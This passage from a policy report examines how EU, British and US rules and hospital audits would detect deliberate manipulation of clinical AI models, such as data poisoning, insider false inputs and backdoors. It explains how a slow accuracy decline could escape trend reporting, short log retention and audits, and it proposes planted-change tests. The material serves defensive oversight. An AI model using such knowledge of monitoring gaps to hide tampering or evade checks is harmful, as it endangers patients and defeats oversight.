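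A low reporting threshold helps only if someone tells the manufacturer about the incident. Under the MDR, governments should encourage health professionals and patients to report suspected incidents. The regulation does not itself oblige hospitals to report them, although national law may. As under the US rules, someone must also suspect the model first.

Article 89 helps preserve evidence after a report. The manufacturer must investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the device in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Retraining the ward model could be such an alteration. The authorities can also open their own investigation. But this protection covers only the device, so the hospital still has to secure its own patient records and access logs.

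### Trend reporting and a slow decline

Article 88 comes closest to addressing slow manipulation. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if the rise could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may expose patients to unacceptable risks. The manufacturer compares the incidents with the frequency foreseen in the device's documentation, using a statistical method and observation period that it chooses and states in its surveillance plan.

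A gradual loss of accuracy can count as an incident under the MDR. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance on AI incidents that the MDR's definition includes a deterioration in a device's performance. It is less clear whether each missed patient counts as an incident. A manufacturer could treat misses within the stated accuracy as a known limitation, or argue that software did not malfunction if it correctly scored a false breathing rate. The EU's regulation for laboratory tests fits prediction errors better because, according to the European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*, its trend reports cover expected erroneous results.

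Suppose the manufacturer of the ward model counts every missed deterioration. This is a generous assumption, since misses that cause serious harm fall under Article 87 instead. At its original sensitivity of 75%, the model should miss 240 of the hospital's 960 deteriorating patients a year. Someone then lowers its sensitivity by a quarter of a percentage point a month, to 69% after two years. In the second year, the model misses about 284 patients.

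| What the manufacturer counts in the second year | Expected | Observed | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses at the hospital, against the original rate | 240 | 284 | 3.3 |
| All misses at the hospital, against the previous year | 256 | 284 | 1.5 |
| Only misses that staff report, if they report one in 20 | 12 | 14 | 0.6 |
| All misses at 50 such hospitals, with manipulation at one | 12,000 | 12,044 | 0.5 |

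Only the first comparison gives clear evidence of a change. It needs a fixed baseline, separate figures for each hospital, and the outcomes of patients whom the model did not flag. The documentation can provide the fixed baseline, but Article 83 requires the manufacturer to update it with surveillance data. If the manufacturer re-estimates the expected miss rate every year, the baseline shifts as the model's performance declines.

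Article 88 makes the manufacturer responsible for counting incidents, although the hospital holds most of the data. A manufacturer that relies on complaints could follow its surveillance plan exactly and still receive only two extra reports in a year.

### Poisoning and altered inputs in the AI Act

The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it and the device either is an AI system or has one as a safety component. The ward model would probably qualify. The Act puts duties on the "provider", usually the manufacturer, and on the "deployer", here the hospital.

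In the European Commission's published text, Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. It is much more specific than the MDR's surveillance articles.

It is unclear how well Article 15 covers insiders. Its general security duty concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, whereas a nurse who enters a false breathing rate has authorised access and exploits no software flaw. The passage on poisoning does not repeat this limit, so a regulator could apply that passage to insiders, but a manufacturer could argue that the limit still applies. A regulator could avoid this argument by relying on another part of Article 15 that applies regardless of motive. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those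 that arise from interaction with people.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how hard these terms are to apply in light of machine-learning research. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards meant to fill in the details were late.

Article 15 also requires the manufacturer to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A hospital can use the stated figure as a fixed reference.

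### Logs and who can read them

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. It specifies the minimum contents of these logs only for certain biometric systems. A clinical model's log might therefore include each score but not the inputs that produced it, unless the manufacturer decides that monitoring requires them.

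The manufacturer and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The manufacturer's duty is in Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Six months is short for a slow manipulation. Even the fastest chart did not detect the ward model's falling flag rate until month 7, when a hospital that kept only the minimum would have lost the logs from month 1.

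Under Article 21 of the EU AI Act (as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu), a regulator can ask a manufacturer for logs, but only those the manufacturer controls. If the model runs on the hospital's servers, the hospital may hold them. Hospitals have to cooperate with the authorities, but the Act does not explicitly give authorities the same right to hospitals' logs.

Article 74 gives regulators full access to the data used to train, validate and test a system, where they need it for their work. They can see the source code only if it is necessary for assessing compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. An inspector who suspected poisoning could run the backdoor screening methods on the manufacturer's data.

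### What hospitals and manufacturers would have to monitor

Article 26 requires a hospital to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions for use, so this duty adds little if the instructions mention only crashes and missing data. A hospital that controls the input data must also ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. This does not directly require the hospital to check that the data are true, and a false breathing rate can be both relevant and typical.

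If the hospital has reason to think that using the model as instructed may put patients at risk, it must inform the manufacturer and the authority and suspend the system. Article 26 does not mention partial suspension, so a hospital that wants to switch off the model on only one ward should first consult the authority.

Under Article 72, the manufacturer must do its own monitoring, which it can combine with its surveillance under the MDR. It must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, including data that "may be provided by deployers". Under that wording, a hospital could provide nothing. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan.

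Article 73, on serious incidents, adds fewer reporting duties for medical devices than for other AI systems. Manufacturers already report deaths and injuries under the MDR, so the AI Act requires a further report only when an incident breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights. If someone poisoned a model so that it missed cancers mainly in one ethnic group, the result might count as unlawful discrimination, though an equal decline in accuracy for all patients probably would not.

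Hospitals have no such exemption. Article 26 requires them to tell the manufacturer immediately about any serious incident they identify. In the Commission's draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Another firm, Latham & Watkins, says that under the draft even an indirect causal link is enough to require a report under Article 73.

### When the AI Act reaches medical devices

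The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk duties. Articles 12, 15, 21 and 26 will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of high-risk uses that includes triage of emergency patients, so some hospital software may have to comply sooner.

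The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73. But these articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) describes the articles' monitoring and incident duties as in force with a grace period. A regulator would probably find it hard to enforce these duties against a device manufacturer before August 2028.

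Many existing models will stay exempt after that. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Routine retraining might not count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, a rule that could cover many public hospitals.

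The duties themselves may also shrink. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip parts of the AI Act because device law gives equal or better protection. This power covers Articles 12 and 15 but not 26, 72 or 73. MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance from the EU's device and AI advisory groups, treats the two laws as complementary, but it dates from June 2025, before the new timetable.

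The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that December, would revise the device rules and move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's product list. Most of the Act, including every article on poisoning, logging and monitoring discussed here, does not apply directly to products in Section B. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices where they were. It also required the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028, so the effect of moving devices would depend on whether device law gained similar requirements. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, opposed the proposed change and asked for more guidance within the existing framework.

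### Great Britain

New surveillance regulations for medical devices took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Like the MDR, the British regulations require a surveillance plan, periodic reports, prompt reports of serious incidents, and reports of significant upward trends in other incidents. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents match the MDR's 15, 10 and two days. The regulations also share the MDR's main weakness, because a manufacturer cannot report a trend in outcomes if it never receives the outcome data.

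The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the British rules, has addressed AI monitoring mainly through trials and consultation. Its AI Airlock programme tests how device rules work for AI, and one of the first projects was FAMOS, the platform that monitored chest X-ray software at NHS trusts. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. The commission asked for evidence on how to keep patients safe as AI systems change, and how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, health care organisations and others.

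| Rules | Name deliberate manipulation? | Require continuous monitoring? | Give regulators access to logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR, Articles 83 to 90 | No | Yes, by the manufacturer | No specific right, but the manufacturer must supply documents needed to assess a serious incident |
| AI Act, for devices from August 2028 | Yes, in Article 15 | Yes, by the manufacturer and the hospital | Yes, if the manufacturer controls the logs |
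| British surveillance regulations | No | Yes, by the manufacturer | No specific right |

### Whether the duties are enough

One view is that regulators already have most of the rules they need, or will by 2028, and should enforce them. They could reject a surveillance plan that relies on complaints, insist on a fixed baseline for each hospital, and inspect training data. A manufacturer could also require data sharing in its instructions for use. Since Article 26 requires hospitals to follow those instructions, this might oblige them to send patient outcome data to the manufacturer, as far as privacy law allows.

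The opposing view is that the rules rely too heavily on companies that cannot observe what happens in the hospital. Even the Mayo Clinic never built the pipeline for outcome data that its monitoring team had planned. A manufacturer would need such a pipeline from every customer, and hospitals might prefer a competitor whose instructions require less of them. Stricter enforcement would not help the manufacturer tell a false breathing rate from a real one.

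Which view is more convincing depends on the type of manipulation. A manufacturer that retrains its model on hospital records has the data and can screen them for poisoning, so enforcement could substantially reduce that risk. The best evidence of input manipulation is usually a second measurement or the patient's full record. The manufacturer has neither, so the hospital has to check.

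## What hospitals audit in practice

Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they check at least some of them for accuracy and monitor them after deployment. The national survey that collected these responses has no questions about manipulation, so a hospital could report doing every check the survey covers without having looked for manipulation.

### What hospitals report

The latest national figures appear to be from 2024, when 2,253 hospitals answered the American Hospital Association's yearly survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the survey and found that the share of hospitals with predictive models in their record systems rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The table covers only those hospitals and counts checks made with a hospital's own data.

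| Check | Any model, 2023 | Any model, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | "Don't know", 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% | 21% |
| After deployment | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that check any of their models for accuracy or bias hardly changed, but more hospitals now check most of their models. An earlier study of the 2023 answers, reported by MedTech Dive, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated their accuracy, close to the table's figure for hospitals that checked all or most of their models.

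Only about 3% of hospitals reported no monitoring after deployment, while respondents at another 18% did not know whether their hospital did any. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer, so someone in another department may have been monitoring the models without the respondent's knowledge.

Among hospitals with predictive models, 38% of independent hospitals monitored all or most of their models after deployment, compared with 62% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems. Independent hospitals are often small, so they also need longer to collect enough cases to detect a change.

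Hospitals reported all of these figures themselves, and 49% of those surveyed did not reply. Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences in size, ownership and location, but hospitals with good monitoring may still have been more willing to answer.

Hospitals look worse in commercial surveys. In one by the market research firm Black Book, 37% of hospitals reported incomplete tracking of data inputs and model versions, according to HIT Consultant. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, 72% of whom said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Imprivata, which sells digital security, commissioned that survey. If the finding is even roughly right, many hospitals have models that no auditor knows about.

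### What the survey leaves out

The survey does not cover how often hospitals check their models, whether they use a fixed reference, or whether the people who supply the data can also edit the outcomes. A hospital that updates a control chart every day could therefore give the same answer about monitoring after deployment as one that checked its model once, a month after launch. The Mayo Clinic's platform, which never measured accuracy, would probably also have counted as monitoring.

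The American Hospital Association's questionnaire (2026) has the same gaps. It does include a question about whether hospitals have information on a model's training data and test results, which an investigator would need.

The survey also asks hospitals who is accountable for evaluating models, with a choice of a senior executive, an AI committee, another committee, department leaders and IT staff. In 2024, 66% of hospitals named a dedicated committee and 41% named IT staff. Chang and colleagues compare this shared responsibility with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. But the survey does not list internal auditors as a choice, so its results cannot show how many hospitals have that third check.

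### What hospitals are advised to do

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI released guidance on using AI responsibly (CHAI, 2025). Its seven elements include data security, continuing quality monitoring and voluntary safety reporting (Becker's Hospital Review, *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*). Quality monitoring could reveal a slow decline in a model's performance, depending on what the hospital measures and what it compares the results with. Both the guidance (Fenwick, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*) and the certification that the Joint Commission has since launched (24x7) are voluntary.

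The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry body that advises the government on cybersecurity, deals with attacks more directly. *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (2025), released in November, announces five strands of the council's work on AI. These include playbooks for responding to poisoned models and corrupted data, and for keeping model backups that staff can verify.

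The council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) advises hospitals to compare a model's current sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and calibration with the vendor's published figures and with the hospital's own results from before deployment. This is the instruction most likely to catch gradual manipulation, because both references are fixed and a slow decline would appear as a growing gap.

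However, under the guide, the hospital handles any significant difference through its process for drift. If staff don't consider manipulation, they would naturally retrain the model on recent data, which may include the false records. The comparison also depends on true outcome labels.

Some of the guide's other advice would help an investigator. It says hospitals should keep every deployed version of a model, and keep the training data for clinical models at least as long as patients can sue for malpractice. That is far longer than the six months that the EU's AI Act requires hospitals to keep logs. The guide is voluntary, although it uses "must" for its baseline requirements.

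### ECRI's reports and the authority to stop a model

In August 2026 ECRI, the nonprofit that the FDA has hired to help measure how AI devices perform, extended its Problem Reporting Network to AI. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, reports that the network now accepts reports of errors, malfunctions and near misses. The network covers AI tools used in patient care as well as medical devices, so hospitals can report problems they do not have to report to the FDA.

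ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance. In the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure either whether errors had occurred or whether errors had reached patients; Pennic's article is inconsistent about which.

The network still depends on someone noticing a problem, and a miss caused by manipulation can look like an ordinary miss. ECRI would be more likely to see a pattern if the same product failed at many hospitals than if someone was altering records at a single hospital.

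ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said hospitals should settle the question "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool, according to Health Data Management. The article distinguishes between the authority to override the tool immediately after someone notices a problem, to suspend it across a unit, and to bring it back. A nurse can usually ignore one low score from the ward model, but a night manager who suspects that the model is missing patients may not know whether they can switch it off or whom to call.

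The council's governance guide says that more than one person should have to authorise a high-impact pause. This would prevent an insider from disabling a model alone, but a hospital that adopts the rule needs two authorised people reachable at night.

### Why an audit can miss manipulation

Hospitals hold the data on patient outcomes, but vendors usually control the model. Of hospitals that use predictive models, 80% get some from the company that supplies their record system. The council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns that hospitals have trouble verifying the integrity of vendors' models. Abtahi and colleagues add that contracts can prevent a hospital from examining a proprietary model closely, and that vendors have reputational and legal reasons to deny that a model has been compromised.

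The vendor could confirm that its model file is unchanged, and the hospital could confirm that average accuracy is normal, without either noticing that false inputs had caused the model to start failing one patient group. The governance guide recommends contracts that give hospitals audit support and, where applicable, access to logs. A hospital has more power to obtain these terms before it buys the model than after an incident.

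Safety and security staff can also hold different parts of the evidence. In the Black Book survey, 33% of hospitals reported unclear ownership of AI governance between IT, quality and safety, and compliance teams. In the earlier example, where one drift alert in 200 came from manipulation, two independent signs together raised the chance of manipulation to 45%. A quality team with only the first sign would estimate 7%, and a security team with only the second would estimate 5%. Each team might reasonably close the case, even though their combined evidence would justify an investigation.

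An audit may also rely on records that the insider can edit. Suppose 2% of the breathing rates recorded on a ward are false, and an auditor compares 100 of the model's inputs with the patients' records. All 100 match, because the model took its values from those records. If a second nurse instead remeasured 100 patients soon after the original entries, the sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one false value. The nurse would still have to distinguish a false value from an honest error or a real change in the patient.

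### How long detection might take

Abtahi and colleagues' estimate of 6 to 12 months, or sometimes years, combines very different hypothetical cases:

| Hypothetical target | Estimated time to detection |
|---|---|
| Program that schedules operating rooms | 3–6 months |
| Radiology model, or language model that advises on treatment | 6–12 months |
| Model that hospitals train together without pooling records | More than a year |
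| Vendor's general medical model, used by many hospitals | More than a year |
| Organ allocation model | 3–5 years |
| Records from AI scribes, falsified through fake patients | More than a year, or never |

Elsewhere the paper gives a detection time of 6 to 24 months for a backdoored model that passes standard tests. All of these periods are expert judgement, and nobody can compare them with real delays because there is no documented poisoning of a deployed clinical model.

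The estimates are plausible if discovery depends on routine monitoring, later studies of patient outcomes, or an insider coming forward. The timing of audits alone could cause similar delays. In the earlier example, the fastest chart showed the ward model's decline in month 7. An auditor who checked that chart once a year would find the decline between months 7 and 19, or after 13 months on average. With an audit every three months, the average would be 8.5 months.

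### Whether privacy law prevents detection

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law can protect manipulators as well as patients. A hospital would have to compare visits across many individuals to discover that several hundred people were posing as patients. HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restrict such comparisons, and Abtahi and colleagues say that most hospitals avoid large searches for anomalies in identifiable records because of the legal risk. They add that the problem is circular, because a hospital needs evidence to take legal action but can obtain it only through the restricted analysis.

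In the same paper, however, Abtahi and colleagues say that both laws permit such analysis if the hospital has a formal procedure and a documented justification, though it must also avoid discriminating against patients whose visits look unusual. They call these conditions substantial operational hurdles, not insurmountable legal barriers. This is milder than the claim in their abstract that privacy regulations substantially delay the detection of subtle poisoning.

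The privacy argument is strongest when investigators need to link identifiable records from several hospitals. It is much weaker for the ward model, because charting monthly flags requires only counts. Investigators would need identifiable records later to compare suspect entries with other evidence, but by then they would have a specific reason to look at particular patients.

### Testing an audit with planted changes

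Schabacker also questioned how much protection a human reviewer gives if the hospital does not know how often reviewers catch important errors. The same question applies to an audit. A hospital could answer it by planting known changes in copied data, where they cannot affect patients:

1. Someone outside the audit team copies 40 sets of records from different wards and periods, each covering two years, to a separate system with the same privacy protections.
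2. That person alters 20 sets in known ways and leaves the other 20 unchanged. The alterations vary in size and affect different things, such as the overall flag rate, one ward's measurements or one patient group's labels.
3. The auditors receive each set one month at a time, without knowing which ones contain changes.
4. They record when they would raise an alarm and what they think has happened.
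5. The tester compares their answers with the key, then deletes the altered copies so that they cannot enter the archive.

Suppose the auditors detect 12 of the 20 altered sets and raise false alarms on two unaltered sets. The detection rate is 60%, but with only 20 altered sets the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. The hospital should check the original records behind the two false alarms before dismissing them, because those records might contain a real fault or manipulation.

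The hospital also has to include the missed changes when it calculates the average delay. If the auditors took eight months on average to find the 12, reporting only that figure would be misleading, because the other eight changes went unnoticed for the full 24 months. Counting those as 24 months raises the average to 14.4 months, which is still too low because the auditors never found them.

This test can measure how well auditors use charts, logs and comparisons between records, but not the value of a second reading at the bedside, because auditors can't remeasure a patient from a copied record. Auditors may look harder when they know a test is under way, so the hospital could mix the altered sets with their regular work. The results cover only the kinds of manipulation the tester thought to include.

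The council's governance guide already recommends attacking high-risk models in controlled tests at least once a year. Those tests are meant to find weaknesses in the AI system, whereas planted changes would also test the people who monitor it. Many hospitals would first need somewhere to run such tests. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 93% of health systems deploy AI but fewer than half have dedicated data environments for testing it.

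The national survey does not cover whether hospitals test their audits this way. Kore and colleagues ran a similar test on X-rays from the Mississauga hospitals, replacing part of each sample and measuring how large the change had to be before their monitor detected it. Their test did not include the staff who would have to read the monitor's alerts. A hospital could include them by continuing the exercise after the alarm until someone decides whether to suspend the model.
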